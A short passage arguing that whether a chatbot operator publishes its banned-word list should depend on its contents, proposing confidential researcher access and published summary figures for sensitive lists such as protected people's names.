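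Whether an operator publishes its banned-word list should depend on what is on it. An operator loses little by publishing a list of common profanities. But publishing a list of people whose names a chatbot must not mention would draw attention to the people the list is supposed to protect. An operator could instead give independent researchers confidential access to such a list and publish the number of entries, the date of the last change and the measured coverage.
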